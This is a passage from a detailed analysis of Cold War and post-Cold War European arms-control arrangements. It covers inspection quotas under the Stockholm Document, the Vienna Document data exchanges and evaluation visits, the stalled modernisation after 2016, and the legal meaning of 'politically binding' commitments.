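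Members of Congress raised a more alarming version of the same problem with Barry, asking how long Soviet troops would need to move into Budapest or Warsaw. He replied that, judging by Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Poland in 1980–81, preparations for such a major move would take well over 36 hours. He claimed only that inspection would help to deter an invasion, not that it would prevent one. His examples suggest there would be time to inspect during the build-up if somebody noticed it and requested an inspection at once.

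*Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, claims that no state could now mass forces for any purpose without facing prompt accountability and mandatory inspection, and that this reduced the risk of surprise attack. That is true only of forces that someone has already detected, and only while the inspection quota lasts. Lundin, in a policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute, argues that because the inspections were so few, they mattered less for preventing surprise attack than for getting on-site inspection accepted as a principle, which gave states confidence that the others intended to comply. He adds that military establishments in several countries, not only in Moscow, had strongly resisted the principle. His view fits the small quota better, although even three visits could be useful to states with good satellites if they saved them for the cases they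 could not explain.

### How a quota runs out

Inspections went to whichever states asked first, and the rules reserved none for the states with the most at stake. Once a host had received three, it could refuse all others until 1 January. Three friendly governments could therefore have inspected the Soviet Union in the first week of January, leaving it able to refuse any more for the rest of the year.

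Annex IV, an obliquely worded statement by the conference chairman, was meant to stop this. It recalls that states have the right to belong or not to belong to international organisations and alliances, and the right to be neutral. It then records that they will not use these rights to "circumvent the purposes of the system of inspection", and in particular the limit of three inspections a year. The details were to follow in interpretative statements in the conference journal. The U.S. Department of State's online copy omits the word "no" from the passage on the limit, which turns it into a duty to accept more than three inspections. The copy printed with Barry's testimony includes the word.

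Remacle writes that allies may not carry out these inspections on one another. The numbered paragraphs of the document contain no such rule, so he probably had in mind the understandings that Annex IV announced. A ban on inspecting allies would explain why Annex IV mentions the freedom to join or leave an alliance, which otherwise seems out of place. Without the annex, a Warsaw Pact member could have withdrawn on paper, declared itself neutral and used up one of the three inspections the Soviet Union had to accept. The annex ruled out changing status for that purpose. The main text may avoid the word "ally" because the conference treated its members as individual states, not as blocs.

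The annex did not stop a neutral government friendly to the host from using up the host's inspection quota. It also did not stop the host's rivals from using up the quota themselves, which was more common. Each of NATO's sixteen members could ask to inspect the Soviet Union, but together with the neutral states they shared three visits a year. If three governments used these visits on routine exercises in the spring, none remained for a crisis in the autumn. Russia's quota ran out in this way in 2014, the year it annexed Crimea.

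A second small model illustrates how early visits can reduce the chance of catching a violation. Suppose that six troop concentrations in a year look equally suspicious from above, that one of them is a real violation, and that other governments inspect each as it appears until they have used their quota of three visits. They have a three in six, or 50 per cent, chance of inspecting the violation. If they have already used two visits on exercises that nobody doubted, the chance falls to one in six, or 17 per cent. A host could exploit this by staging a few conspicuous but lawful manoeuvres early in the year. The best defence was for an alliance to decide together when to use its visits and to keep one in reserve, even though each member had its own right to inspect.

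Neither problem was serious in early practice. States had carried out nine inspections by April 1988, according to a British minister's tally in Hansard. The United States had made three and Britain two, all of Warsaw Pact exercises, while the Soviet Union had made three and East Germany one, all of NATO exercises. No state had inspected an ally, and no inspection had found evidence of non-compliance.

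### What four inspectors could establish

Inspectors were best at checking things they could count. If Moscow had announced no exercise, finding 320 tanks from one division in the field established a violation. If Moscow had announced 200 tanks, the team could photograph the 320 and report the discrepancy. Troops are harder to count than tanks because they sit in vehicles, tents and woods. Inspectors would probably have estimated their number by identifying the units present and multiplying by their usual strength. That method would distinguish a division from an army, but hardly 12,500 men from 13,500, although only the larger force required notice.

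Another limitation was that a low count of tanks could not rule out a violation, although a high one could prove it. Some tanks might have left during the 36 hours before the team entered the country, or been inside a closed installation or just outside the specified area. The team could not inspect a unit that had returned to barracks. Even so, a host that sent its troops home because inspectors were coming had at least ended the concentration that caused the alarm.

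The American officers near Minsk covered about 20 square miles, but according to the Los Angeles Times (1987) they entered no headquarters or operational command posts and saw no communications units. They were still satisfied that the exercise was no larger than the Soviet Union had announced. If they had suspected that two neighbouring exercises were really one under a single command, they would have found it hard to prove, because the document gave inspectors no right to see orders or question officers.

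Inspections could not establish intentions. An inspection team in the summer of 1968 could have counted the Warsaw Pact troops exercising around Czechoslovakia and accurately reported that they were on exercise. To infer that an invasion was coming, governments would have needed to combine the count with other evidence, such as stocks of fuel and ammunition, the movement of field hospitals, and the political quarrel between Moscow and Prague.

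Barry wrote to the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe that deception could defeat every form of verification, but that a pattern of it would become evident and do substantial political damage to the government responsible. His argument depends on repeated attempts, because a single deception might go unnoticed. With three visits a year, a pattern could take a long time to appear.

A state with doubts could ask for an explanation instead of an inspection. Paragraph 98 entitled every state to "timely clarification" from any other about how that state was applying the measures, with no limit on the number of questions. But a written answer was only the host's own account, which was all that Western diplomats had been able to ask for over ZAPAD-81. If inspectors found a violation, Barry expected other states to treat their own obligations as suspended, though the document contained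 no procedure for this. It also gave nobody the task of ruling on a disputed report, so each government that received one had to decide whether to believe it.

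## What the Vienna Documents added

The Stockholm rules covered forces on exercise but did not require states to report regularly on those forces when they were at home. An inspector who counted 320 tanks at an exercise had no official figure for how many the division normally had. Under the Vienna Document 1990, states began exchanging these figures every year and letting one another check them at the units' home bases. They also set up a procedure for questioning another state about military activity that looked unusual.

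Thirty-four states adopted the first edition, the OSCE's *Document of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1990), on 17 November 1990, and it took effect on 1 January 1991. It restated the Stockholm measures with changes and added new ones, so a defence ministry could work from this text alone. Later editions followed the same pattern.

The break-up of the Soviet Union increased the number of possible inspections more than any revision of the text did. The OSCE's *Vienna Document 1994* (1994) lists 53 states, including Yugoslavia, which the others had suspended. Fifteen were former Soviet republics, and each had to accept three inspections a year. Together they could receive 45 a year, compared with three for the Soviet Union, although Russia's own quota was still three.

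### Thresholds and limits

| | Stockholm 1986 | Vienna 1990 | Vienna 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a land exercise | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
| Notice of a landing or parachute drop | 3,000 troops | 3,000 troops | 3,000 troops |
| Observers at a land exercise | 17,000 troops | 17,000 troops | 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
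| Observers at a landing or parachute drop | 5,000 troops | 5,000 troops | 3,500 troops |
| Banned unless in the annual calendar | Above 40,000 troops | Above 40,000 troops | Above 40,000 troops or 900 tanks |
| Banned unless in the two-year forecast | Above 75,000 troops | Above 40,000 troops | Above 40,000 troops or 900 tanks |
| Limit on the number of large exercises | None | None | One above 40,000 troops or 900 tanks in two years; six a year between 13,000 troops or 300 tanks and that size |
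| Inspections a state must accept each year | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Evaluation visits a state must accept each year | None | One per 60 units, at most 15 | One per 60 units, at most 15 |

According to the OSCE's commentary on the latest edition, the *Vienna Document 2011*, the thresholds last changed in 1992. The 2011 text keeps the notification and observation levels shown in the 1994 column.

The lower thresholds closed some gaps in the Stockholm rules. A Soviet division of 12,000 men, which could once exercise unannounced if it left enough tanks behind, was now well above the threshold for notice. Tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery now also counted in deciding whether a state had to invite observers, which under Stockholm had depended on troop numbers alone. The 1990 text also required states to name in their notices every formation and unit taking part, down to brigade or regiment, although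 the Soviet side had refused in Stockholm to name even divisions.

The limits on large exercises were a bigger departure, since NATO had resisted Eastern proposals for them throughout the 1980s. Of the six medium-sized exercises allowed each year, only three could exceed 25,000 troops or 400 tanks, and a state could not hold more than three exercises above 13,000 troops or 300 tanks at the same time. NATO probably found this easier to accept once the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and it no longer expected to rehearse the defence of West Germany with 80,000 men. The limits applied to each state separately, and a state could hold any number of exercises below 13,000 troops and 300 tanks. Every edition kept the exemption for alert exercises.

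The states also changed the terms for requesting an inspection. In 1990 a government still had to give its reasons, and could ask only if it doubted compliance. By 1994 neither condition applied. An inspecting state could also invite other states to join its four-person team, although the visit counted as its own. A request was therefore less of an accusation, which probably made governments readier to use the right, but also made it easier to use the three visits on exercises that raised no concern.

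### The yearly exchange of data

By 15 December each year, every state sends all the others a description of its forces in the zone of application, valid from 1 January. It sets out the chain of command down to the brigade or regiment and, for each land formation and combat unit, gives:

- its name and the headquarters above it;
- the location of its own headquarters;
- whether it is active, meaning manned at more than 15 per cent of its authorised combat strength;
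- its authorised number of personnel in peacetime;
- its tanks, armoured combat vehicles, helicopters, artillery of 100 mm calibre or above, vehicle-mounted anti-tank missile launchers and bridge-laying vehicles, by type.

For air units, the state reports the home airfield, the personnel, and the number of combat aircraft and helicopters of each type. It does not report warships, so the only naval forces covered are land-based aircraft and amphibious troops.

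These figures made exercise notices easier to check. A government could look up the units named in a notice, add up their tanks and troops, and compare the total with the strength announced. If three full regiments were on exercise and the host reported only 8,000 troops, other governments would at least have reason to ask about the difference. Under the Stockholm Document, analysts had to rely on their own intelligence for the usual strength of a division.

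The personnel figure is a unit's authorised strength, not the number of troops actually present. A regiment could be far below that figure, or above it after a call-up of reservists. To cover such increases, the 1994 text required a state to report in advance if it planned to add more than 1,500 troops to an active combat unit, or more than 5,000 to a larger formation, for over 21 days. It also had to report plans to activate a dormant unit with more than 2,000 troops for that long. Plans not included in the December exchange required 42 days' notice, with the usual exception for alerts. Without this rule, a government could have brought its army up to war strength in barracks without holding a notifiable exercise.

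States also tell one another each December which major weapons they plan to deploy in the coming year, how many, and whether these will add to or replace existing ones. In 1994 they agreed to supply technical data and photographs for each type of equipment, partly to help inspectors tell armoured personnel carriers from "look-alikes", vehicles that resemble them from outside but have a different interior. For look-alikes, states had to include a photograph of the inside.

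States report their military budgets on a separate timetable, within two months of approval at home, in a standard United Nations format. By 1994 they had widened this into an exchange on defence planning, which covers doctrine, the intended size and structure of the forces, training programmes, major purchases, past spending and, where available, estimates for the next five years. Unlike almost everything else in the document, this exchange also applies outside the zone of application. The United States therefore has to describe plans for its forces worldwide, and Russia for those beyond the Urals, though only in general terms. The requirement is also weaker than the one for unit data, since an estimate that a ministry has not made counts as "not available". Other states can send questions, but the text describes the exchanges as "informational only".

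### Evaluation visits

From 1 July 1991, states could check the December figures by visiting the units concerned. Each state must accept one evaluation visit a year for every 60 units it reports, or part of 60, up to a maximum of 15. A country with 200 units must therefore accept four visits, and one with 1,800 must accept 15 rather than 30.

Further limits spread the visits out. One state may use no more than a fifth of another's quota, or one visit if that quota is below five. No unit has to receive more than two visits a year, or more than one from the same state, and no state has to receive two teams at once.

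The visiting state names the unit and the date five days ahead, and the host replies within 48 hours. The commander or deputy first briefs the team on the unit's personnel and major equipment, and the host then lets the team see both in their normal locations. At a division or corps headquarters, the host may limit the visit to what belongs directly to that formation and leave out its subordinate regiments. The team has no access to sensitive points. Afterwards it sends its report to every participating state.

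Evaluation visits differ from inspections in nearly every practical respect:

| | Inspection | Evaluation visit |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is a notifiable activity under way? | Does the unit match its reported data? |
| Place | An area the inspecting state chooses, outside closed installations | The home base of a declared unit |
| Notice | Entry within 36 hours of the request | Five days |
| Length | Up to 48 hours | One working day, up to 12 hours |
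| Team | Up to four inspectors | Up to two, plus an interpreter |
| Yearly quota | Three for every state | One to 15, according to the number of units |
| Postponement | Only for force majeure | The host may declare a unit unavailable up to five times, for 30 days in all |

If a unit is away from its base, the host may offer a visit to the unit's current location. Otherwise the team can visit the empty barracks and at least confirm that the unit has left.

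Random choice works better for these visits than for inspections. An exercise lasts a fortnight and could be anywhere, whereas a unit has an address and, if the state has misreported it, will probably stay misreported all year. If a fraction *f* of a state's units do not match their data, and each team notices any mismatch at the unit it visits, the chance that *n* visits to randomly chosen units find at least one is about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A state with 600 units must accept ten visits, so if a tenth of its entries are false, the chance of discovery is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. For a state that must accept only one visit, with the same share of false entries, the chance is 10 per cent. In the earlier model of a blind search by three inspection teams, it was below one per cent.

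The calculation assumes that five days are too short to correct the mismatch, but a commander might well borrow 20 tanks from the next regiment in that time, or send 20 away. The calculation also covers only units that the state has declared. Evaluators may visit only reported units in their reported locations, so they could not visit a regiment missing from the list, and inspectors could not enter its barracks either. Leaving units off the list also reduces the number of visits a state must accept. Other governments would have to find an undeclared regiment by satellite or observe it outside its barracks.

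At first, dormant units also could not be checked. A statement annexed to the 1990 document recorded that the states still had to find a way to check units they activated for routine training, and the 1994 document allowed visits to these units while they were activated.

### Asking about unusual activity

The consultation procedure introduced in 1990 has neither the quotas that limit inspection and evaluation nor the threshold at which the duty to notify begins. In the 2011 edition it opens Chapter III, on risk reduction, and states usually call it "Chapter III".

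The Vienna Document's consultation mechanism covers "unusual and unscheduled" activities of military forces outside their normal peacetime locations that are militarily significant and raise a security concern for another state. A force of 5,000 troops near a disputed border could qualify, although it would be too small to require notice as an ordinary exercise.

The worried state sends a request stating the cause of its concern and, as far as it can, the type and location of the activity. The other state must reply within 48 hours, answering the questions and adding any information that might clarify matters. All the participating states receive both messages. If the reply does not satisfy it, the requesting state can ask for a meeting with the other government, a meeting of all the participating states, or both in turn. Each must convene within 48 hours. If the two governments cannot agree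 on a place for their own meeting, they hold it at the Conflict Prevention Centre, an office of the organisation. The state that replied may invite other interested states to it.

If a government sends its request at 08:00 on a Monday, the reply is due by 08:00 on Wednesday. If the government asks for a bilateral meeting as soon as it has read the reply, that meeting takes place by Friday morning, and a meeting of all the states could follow by Sunday morning. The government could save two days by going straight to the full meeting. Inspectors could reach the area by Tuesday night if the host had any quota left, so a government worried about an imminent attack would be unwise to rely on the consultation alone.

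The procedure sets a deadline for the reply but no standard for its quality. A government can meet the requirement by writing that the troops are on routine training and will go home in due course. It can also dispute that the activity is unusual, significant, or outside the forces' normal locations. In the 1990 and 1994 texts, the states involved "undertake to be represented" at the full meeting but face no penalty for staying away. The 1994 text added that the states' permanent body would use all its competences to contribute to a solution. That body decides by consensus, so the state under suspicion can block any conclusion it dislikes.

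Asking for an explanation can still be useful, because a false reply is on record with every other participating state and a refusal to reply is informative. But the procedure does not make a state withdraw its troops, as became clear when states invoked it over Ukraine in 2014 and 2021.

Under the 1990 document, the states also set up a direct computer link between their capitals as the preferred way to send these messages. The link ran over public data networks where possible, did not require encryption, and needed only an ordinary personal computer at each end. Each state had to have someone available to receive messages at any hour.

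### Voluntary visits, regional agreements and the yearly meeting

By 1994 the states had added a gentler provision, under which a government whose military activities cause concern can invite foreign representatives, including those of the worried states, to see the area. The host decides on the numbers and arrangements, so a visit will mostly reassure people who already partly trust the host. Ukraine was the first to use the provision, in 2014.

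The 1994 text also encouraged neighbours to agree on stricter rules among themselves, such as telling each other about small exercises near their common border. In 1999 the states gave these regional measures their own chapter. They feared local conflicts that rules designed for two large alliances would miss, according to *The Vienna Document* (2023), a fact sheet by the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. Small neighbours may come into conflict without ever holding an exercise of 9,000 troops, and some of the resulting agreements set lower thresholds for notice and observation.

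Since 1991, all the states have met once a year to discuss how they have applied the measures. By 1994, a state that had failed to send its data had to explain why at this meeting and say when it would send the data. States can use the meeting to clear up misunderstandings and collect proposals, but they do not decide there whether a state has broken the rules.

### How the states change the text

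Changes to the Vienna Document need the consent of every participating state in the Forum for Security Co-operation, the OSCE body that negotiates on military matters. Until 1999 the states negotiated each new edition as a package and published it when it was ready, but this practice then stalled for 11 years.

Part of the cause was a separate treaty, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which Russia suspended in 2007. Von Arx (2012), in *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control*, describes the CFE Treaty, the Vienna Document and the Open Skies Treaty as complementary. Shakirov (2019), in *The Future of the Vienna Document*, quotes von Arx as saying that some states would no longer negotiate on the Vienna Document because of the suspension, while Russia put forward proposals drawn from a revised version of the CFE Treaty. Shakirov, an analyst at the PIR Center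 in Moscow, adds that the document had not been a priority for Western governments in the 2000s anyway.

Russia initiated the way out, a change of procedure that let states adopt easy changes without first settling the hard questions. In May 2010 the Forum agreed that it could amend individual provisions by separate decisions, labelled "Vienna Document Plus". Each decision takes effect on the day of adoption unless it specifies otherwise, and replaces the corresponding passage in the old text. The Forum is to hold a special meeting at least every five years to reissue the whole document with the accumulated changes.

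The Forum agreed on the easy changes quickly, adopting nine decisions in 2010 and 2011 and incorporating them into the Vienna Document 2011. Inspecting states were now to take account of the host's national and religious holidays. Hosts received a list of topics for briefings and could demonstrate a new weapon before formally deploying it. The OSCE's *Journal of the 665th Plenary Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation* records that Turkey and Cyprus attached interpretative statements to the decision. Such statements let a government formally state its own interpretation without withholding consent.

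The OSCE's commentary called the result "more than a technical update", chiefly because states had committed to regular reissues. It also acknowledged that the thresholds did not reflect how much Europe's armies had shrunk since 1992. About eighteen proposals were still pending, including lower thresholds, more inspections, notice of large military transits and an exchange of data on navies. In 2012 and 2013 the Forum adopted four more Vienna Document Plus decisions, two of them proposed by Russia. One, from 2012, encouraged states to give voluntary notice of their most significant exercises even when these fell below the thresholds. States did not reach agreement on the larger proposals.

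### The blocked update

The first reissue under the five-year rule was due in 2016. Before 2014 Russia had repeatedly proposed modernising the document, but the United States and its allies were uninterested, according to the Arms Control Association. After relations collapsed over Ukraine, Western governments wanted new rules and Russia did not. The Forum held its special meeting on 9 November 2016 but failed to reach consensus.

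Western states mainly wanted to tighten the rules on alerts and lower the thresholds, because Russia began large exercises without notice, as alerts, and kept others just under the 13,000 troops at which a host must invite observers. They also wanted more detailed rules on dangerous incidents between aircraft or ships. In December 2018, at a meeting of OSCE foreign ministers in Milan, they failed to get even a decision that mentioned the need to modernise the document. In 2019 Germany submitted a full package of proposals with 33 co-sponsors, including all other NATO members as well as Sweden, Finland, Georgia and Ukraine. Russia rejected it categorically, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025), which blames Russia for the lack of any update since 2016.

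Russian officials openly explained why they would not agree to update the Vienna Document. Shakirov (2019), in *Vienna Document Update Awaiting Better Days*, quotes Russia's condition for any modernisation, that NATO abandon its "policy of containment of Russia", respect Russian interests and restore normal relations, including between the armed forces. In June 2018 Anton Mazur, the head of the Russian arms control delegation in Vienna, said that NATO countries were unwilling to limit their freedom of action or to discuss conventional arms control in Europe, and that no update was possible unless that changed. According to Shakirov, Russia also thought a reissued document would falsely signal that co-operation was continuing as before.

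This reversed the linkage that some Western states had made after 2007. It has some logic, since states can fairly ask why they should show more of their forces to an alliance that accepts no limits on its own. But Russia had a more immediate interest in refusing, because the proposed changes would have mainly affected its own exercises. Wess Mitchell, the American assistant secretary of state, said in Milan that Russia had made clear it saw no need for military transparency. He overstated the case, because Russia was still receiving inspectors and, earlier in 2018, had proposed that both countries reaffirm their commitment to the existing document. Russia wanted to keep the 2011 rules and saw no reason to accept the burden of new ones.

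The amendment procedure made that position easy to hold. When the Forum fails to agree on a reissue, the old text stays in force, so a government satisfied with it loses nothing by refusing changes. A document that lapsed unless renewed would have given Russia a reason to bargain in 2016, but it could also have left Europe without data exchanges or inspections.

The Forum tried again when the next reissue was due. The OSCE's *Journal of the 990th Special Plenary Meeting* lists statements on reissuing the document by Britain, the United States, Canada, France and Russia, and by Slovenia for the European Union. Slovenia's role dates the session to the second half of 2021, when it held the EU presidency. No new edition followed, and a few months later Russia stopped applying the existing one. In December 2025 the thresholds were still those of 1992.

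## What "politically binding" means

The states made the measures in the Vienna Document politically binding. A government that accepts a politically binding commitment firmly undertakes to carry it out, and other governments can hold it to that commitment, but breaking it does not violate international law. Russia therefore broke its commitment, but did not breach a treaty, when it stopped applying the document.

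### Neither voluntary nor legal

The Stockholm Document deals with its own status in a single sentence, which says that the measures "are politically binding" (paragraph 101 in the copy printed by the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe). The document does not define the term, but its wording gives some guidance. States "will" give notice and "will" invite observers, where treaty drafters would normally write "shall". Paragraph 26 also uses "obligations" for what states owe one another under international law and "commitments" for what they owe one another within the CSCE.

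The Final Act did not require governments to invite observers, and the State Department told the Commission that Eastern governments had invited them to fewer than half of the exercises they announced. The Stockholm Document made invitations an obligation, so a government that invited nobody to a 20,000-troop exercise in 1987 would have broken a commitment. Before the Stockholm conference ended, the State Department wrote that it wanted the new measures to be "mandatory, not voluntary", although no "enforcement measures" would be available. It hoped that verification would make a breach politically damaging.

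| | Voluntary | Politically binding | Legally binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Inviting observers under the Final Act | Inviting observers under the Stockholm Document | Accepting inspectors under the CFE Treaty |
| Has the state promised to do it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can other states accuse it of a breach? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can they claim reparation? | No | No | Yes |
| Can they respond by suspending legal obligations they owe it? | No | No | Yes, within limits |
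| Must the states register the text with the United Nations? | No | No | Yes |

The row on suspending legal obligations is based on a distinction in *The Legal Significance of CSCE/OSCE Documents* (Fastenrath 1997). A state may always respond to a broken promise with unfriendly but lawful acts. It may depart from its own legal obligations only if the other state has violated a legal obligation too. If the Soviet Union had hidden an exercise in 1988, Britain could have cancelled a minister's visit to Moscow, but it could not lawfully have closed its airports to Soviet airliners in breach of an aviation treaty.

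Fastenrath thinks that the difference matters little in diplomacy, because states rarely go to court or take reprisals of this kind. He thinks the important thing in the last years of the Cold War was that a government could appeal to agreed rules in meetings that the other side could not leave without serious political damage. His argument is more convincing for human rights than for military measures. Soviet citizens could quote the Final Act against their own government, but few could have known whether an exercise had passed 13,000 troops.

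### How the states avoided making a treaty

International lawyers generally agree that an agreement is legally binding only if the states intend it to be. That intention is often hard to establish, and Schachter (1977), in *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements*, warns against inferring it from how precise a text is. Many treaties of friendship or cultural co-operation contain little except broad aims, while governments can make exact promises that have no legal force. The Stockholm Document, which sets a 42-day notice period and a 300-tank threshold for notifying military activities, is more precise than many treaties.

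Governments can dispute the status of an unclear text for decades. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin concluded the Yalta agreement in 1945, and the State Department published it in its series of executive agreements. In 1956 the department told Japan that the United States regarded the agreement as a statement of common purposes, with no legal effect in transferring territory. In 1969 a Soviet representative still maintained that Yalta had laid down important rules of international law.

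In Helsinki, Western delegations, and the United States in particular, wanted to prevent such a dispute. But the Soviet Union, Switzerland and Romania objected to an explicit statement that the Final Act was not a treaty, so the delegations made the point indirectly. Article 102 of the United Nations Charter requires members to register every treaty and international agreement with the organization. The Final Act asks the Finnish government to send the text to the Secretary-General and describes it as "not eligible for registration under Article 102". Finland's covering letter, which the major governments had helped draft, explained that a treaty or international agreement would have been eligible.

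This clause is better evidence that the text is not a treaty than a failure to register it would be. As Fastenrath points out, an unregistered treaty is still valid, and the only penalty is that states cannot invoke it before a United Nations body, including the International Court of Justice. But governments that declare a text ineligible for registration must mean that it is not a treaty, because otherwise they would be announcing that they intend to breach the Charter. Aldo Moro, speaking as Italian prime minister while Italy held the presidency of the European Community, told the Helsinki summit that the obligations had no legal character. He said they rested on political and moral responsibility, and that states had to undertake them in good faith.

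Fastenrath suspects that the governments were mainly worried about their own parliaments' procedures, which would have delayed the Final Act and might have defeated it. The same governments were willing to use treaties for other purposes. Two days after adopting the Vienna Document 1990, the members of the two alliances signed the CFE Treaty, which limited their tanks, artillery and aircraft and required ratification.

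### What follows from a political commitment

Schachter first concludes that a state which breaks a non-binding agreement does not have to make reparation, and that the other states cannot seek a judicial remedy. He bases this on what states do. He found no sign that governments had ever treated such an agreement like a contract that either side may end at any time, though lawyers could in theory do so. A breach before the agreement ended would then still be a legal wrong.

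A government that makes a politically binding commitment is not free to act as if it had agreed to nothing. Schachter identifies two effects of such a commitment, one inside the state and one between states. Inside the state, it works as an instruction to officials. A defence ministry that had accepted the Stockholm Document had to plan its exercises early enough to list them in the annual calendar due each November, and to find officers to escort inspectors at short notice.

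Between states, the commitment entitles each government to question the others about matters that used to be their own business. Fastenrath concludes that the CSCE documents have made large manoeuvres an international matter, so asking about them no longer counts as intervention in a state's internal affairs. The dispute over ZAPAD-81 already followed this pattern. Barry told the Commission that when Washington complained, Moscow answered that the exercise took place outside the 250-kilometre strip. If he reported the answer correctly, Moscow was arguing about what the Final Act required and did not claim that it could ignore the Act.

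Such commitments can last, though a legislature can override them. In 1908 the American and Japanese foreign ministers agreed that Japan would restrict the emigration of labourers to the United States, and that the United States would not pass laws discriminating against Japanese immigrants. Both governments observed this "gentlemen's agreement" for 16 years, until Congress overrode it with a discriminatory immigration law in 1924.

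A political commitment is also easier to end than a treaty. Schachter writes that states can end such a commitment expressly or by disregarding it on a large enough scale, although a single breach does not end it. The Stockholm Document has no withdrawal clause, so a government could leave without giving notice or reasons. Other governments might therefore have found it hard to tell whether a state had left or was only failing to comply.

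### Barry's two remedies

In November 1986 the Commission's chairman asked Barry in writing what "politically binding" meant. Barry replied that all participants had made "solemn undertakings to comply" and that non-compliance had two remedies, inspection and suspension of obligations.

Neither inspection nor suspension is a remedy in the usual legal sense, because neither repairs the harm or compels the offender to do anything. Inspection establishes whether a breach has occurred. Suspension allows the other states to stop carrying out their own commitments, which can hurt them as much as the offender. Suppose the Soviet Union had hidden a 30,000-troop exercise and the sixteen NATO states had responded by no longer announcing theirs. Moscow would have lost NATO's notices, but it would probably have stopped sending its own and admitting inspectors. Austria and Finland, which had done nothing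 wrong, would have lost NATO's notices too. If NATO had continued to inform them, the contents might well have reached Moscow. Refusing Soviet inspectors would have been easier to aim at the offender alone.

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets conditions under which states may suspend their treaty obligations after a serious breach. No such rules exist for political commitments, so each government decides for itself when to suspend its obligations and how many to suspend. This helps states that have been wronged, but also states looking for an excuse to suspend their obligations.

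The chairman said that the Soviet Union had been willing to accept the political consequences of a violation in 1981, and asked Barry what would prevent it from doing so again. "Nothing," Barry answered. He argued that a violation would now do the Soviet Union more political damage, and that in some future crisis the measures might affect its decisions "at the margin".

### What good faith and reliance add

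Political commitments can have some legal consequences through the general principles of good faith and estoppel. Estoppel prevents a state from going back on a position when others have reasonably relied on it. Schachter gives the example of a gentlemen's agreement on how to distribute seats in an international body. If a government that is party to the agreement later challenges the validity of an election held under it, the body could reasonably hold that the government is estopped from doing so.

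Fastenrath accepts that good faith protects a state, but only if that state expected the others to keep the agreement, acted on that expectation, and would suffer damage if they broke it. He rejects any wider duty to comply, because it would make political agreements legally binding by the "back door".

Under this test, most breaches of the Stockholm Document would have had no legal consequences. If a government failed to announce an exercise, the other states lost information, but they would have struggled to show that they had acted differently because they expected a notice. The case would be stronger if a host admitted an inspection team and then prosecuted one of the inspectors for photographing its tanks. The inspecting state would have sent its officer only because the host had promised immunity, and the harm would be obvious.

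A political commitment also does not release a state from its treaty obligations. In 1989 Hungary allowed East German citizens to escape to the West, although a treaty with East Germany obliged it to stop them. Hungary cited the Final Act and other CSCE documents as justification. Fastenrath considers this justification insufficient, because the Final Act gives priority to obligations under international law. In his view Hungary's conduct was lawful only if the treaty was void for violating fundamental human rights.

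States can, however, turn political commitments into legal ones. In 1992 Germany concluded treaties with Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Romania that incorporated the CSCE's commitments on national minorities. Those commitments became legally binding between Germany and each of these countries, but remained only politically binding for the other CSCE states.

### Two kinds of commitment in one document

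Paragraph 101 of the Stockholm Document covers only "the measures adopted", which begin at paragraph 29 with the rules on notice. The states "declared" the contents of paragraphs 9 to 27 but did not adopt them as measures. Most of these paragraphs concern the ban on the threat or use of force, which the states recalled as an existing obligation, consistent with the United Nations Charter. Paragraph 16 describes any breach of the ban as a violation of international law.

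The ban on the use of force was legally binding before the conference met, and repeating it in a political document did not weaken it. If a state had massed 60,000 troops without notice and then invaded its neighbour, it would have broken a political commitment by hiding the troops and a legal obligation by invading. The neighbour could have claimed reparation for the invasion but not for the missing notice. Repeating the ban may have strengthened it slightly. Fastenrath notes that in its 1986 judgment on American actions against Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice treated the Final Act's principles as evidence of what states accepted as law on the use of force.

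The declaration on force had been a Soviet proposal. Barry told the Commission that Western negotiators had filled it with their own themes, including opposition to the Brezhnev doctrine, the Soviet claim to a right to intervene in other socialist countries. Under paragraph 15, the ban on force therefore applies whether or not two states are allies. Barry was still very sceptical of such general statements, but he expected to monitor the specific rules on military activities and insist on compliance with them. He thus thought the legally weaker part of the document was more useful, mainly because other governments could see when a state had broken it.

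### The inspectors' immunity

In paragraphs 51 and 85 of the Stockholm Document, the states promised observers, inspectors and their auxiliary staff the privileges and immunities in the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the 1961 treaty that protects embassies and their staff. This promise was hard to keep by political means alone, because the treaty does not cover an army officer who arrives for a two-day inspection unless he is already accredited as a diplomat.

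A defence ministry can send out notices and escort inspectors on its own authority, but an inspector's immunity is effective only if the courts recognise it. If an inspector's car injures a cyclist in Norfolk, the police must decide whether to charge the inspector, and a judge must decide whether to hear the cyclist's claim. British courts apply British law, under which even a ratified treaty does not generally change people's rights until Parliament legislates. A political document certainly could not take away the cyclist's right to sue.

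The British government therefore introduced a bill, which Sir Geoffrey Howe, the foreign secretary, presented to the Commons in October 1987 (Hansard 1987). In the Lords the following January, Lord Glenarthur, a Foreign Office minister, described the Stockholm Document as "not a treaty with legal force" but a political commitment (Hansard). The *Arms Control and Disarmament (Privileges and Immunities) Act 1988* extends the existing law on diplomats to observers and inspectors whom another state has designated under the Document. Auxiliary staff have the narrower protection of an embassy's technical staff, who can face civil claims over what they do off duty. If there is doubt about whether someone qualifies, a certificate from the Secretary of State settles the facts.

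The Act received Royal Assent on 9 February 1988, more than 13 months after the Stockholm measures took effect. Britain had already invited foreign officers to observe Purple Warrior, an exercise in Scotland, in November 1987, and every Warsaw Pact state except Romania sent some. Lord Glenarthur reported that the visit had gone smoothly and said that many observers were likely to be diplomats or military attachés already accredited in London, who had immunity anyway. Any others had to rely on the government's good will until the Act was in force. Sweden, which had hosted the conference, took even longer. Its parliament's justice committee was dealing with a similar amendment in the 1988–89 session (Justitieutskottet, *Ändring i lagen om immunitet och privilegier i vissa fall*).

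The British Act also allows the government to extend these immunities by order, with the approval of both Houses, to inspectors under any later arms control "agreement or arrangement". The word "arrangement" leaves room for further documents that are not treaties. However, ministers first intended to use the power for a treaty, and in April 1988 the government asked the Commons to approve an order covering inspectors under the INF Treaty (Hansard).

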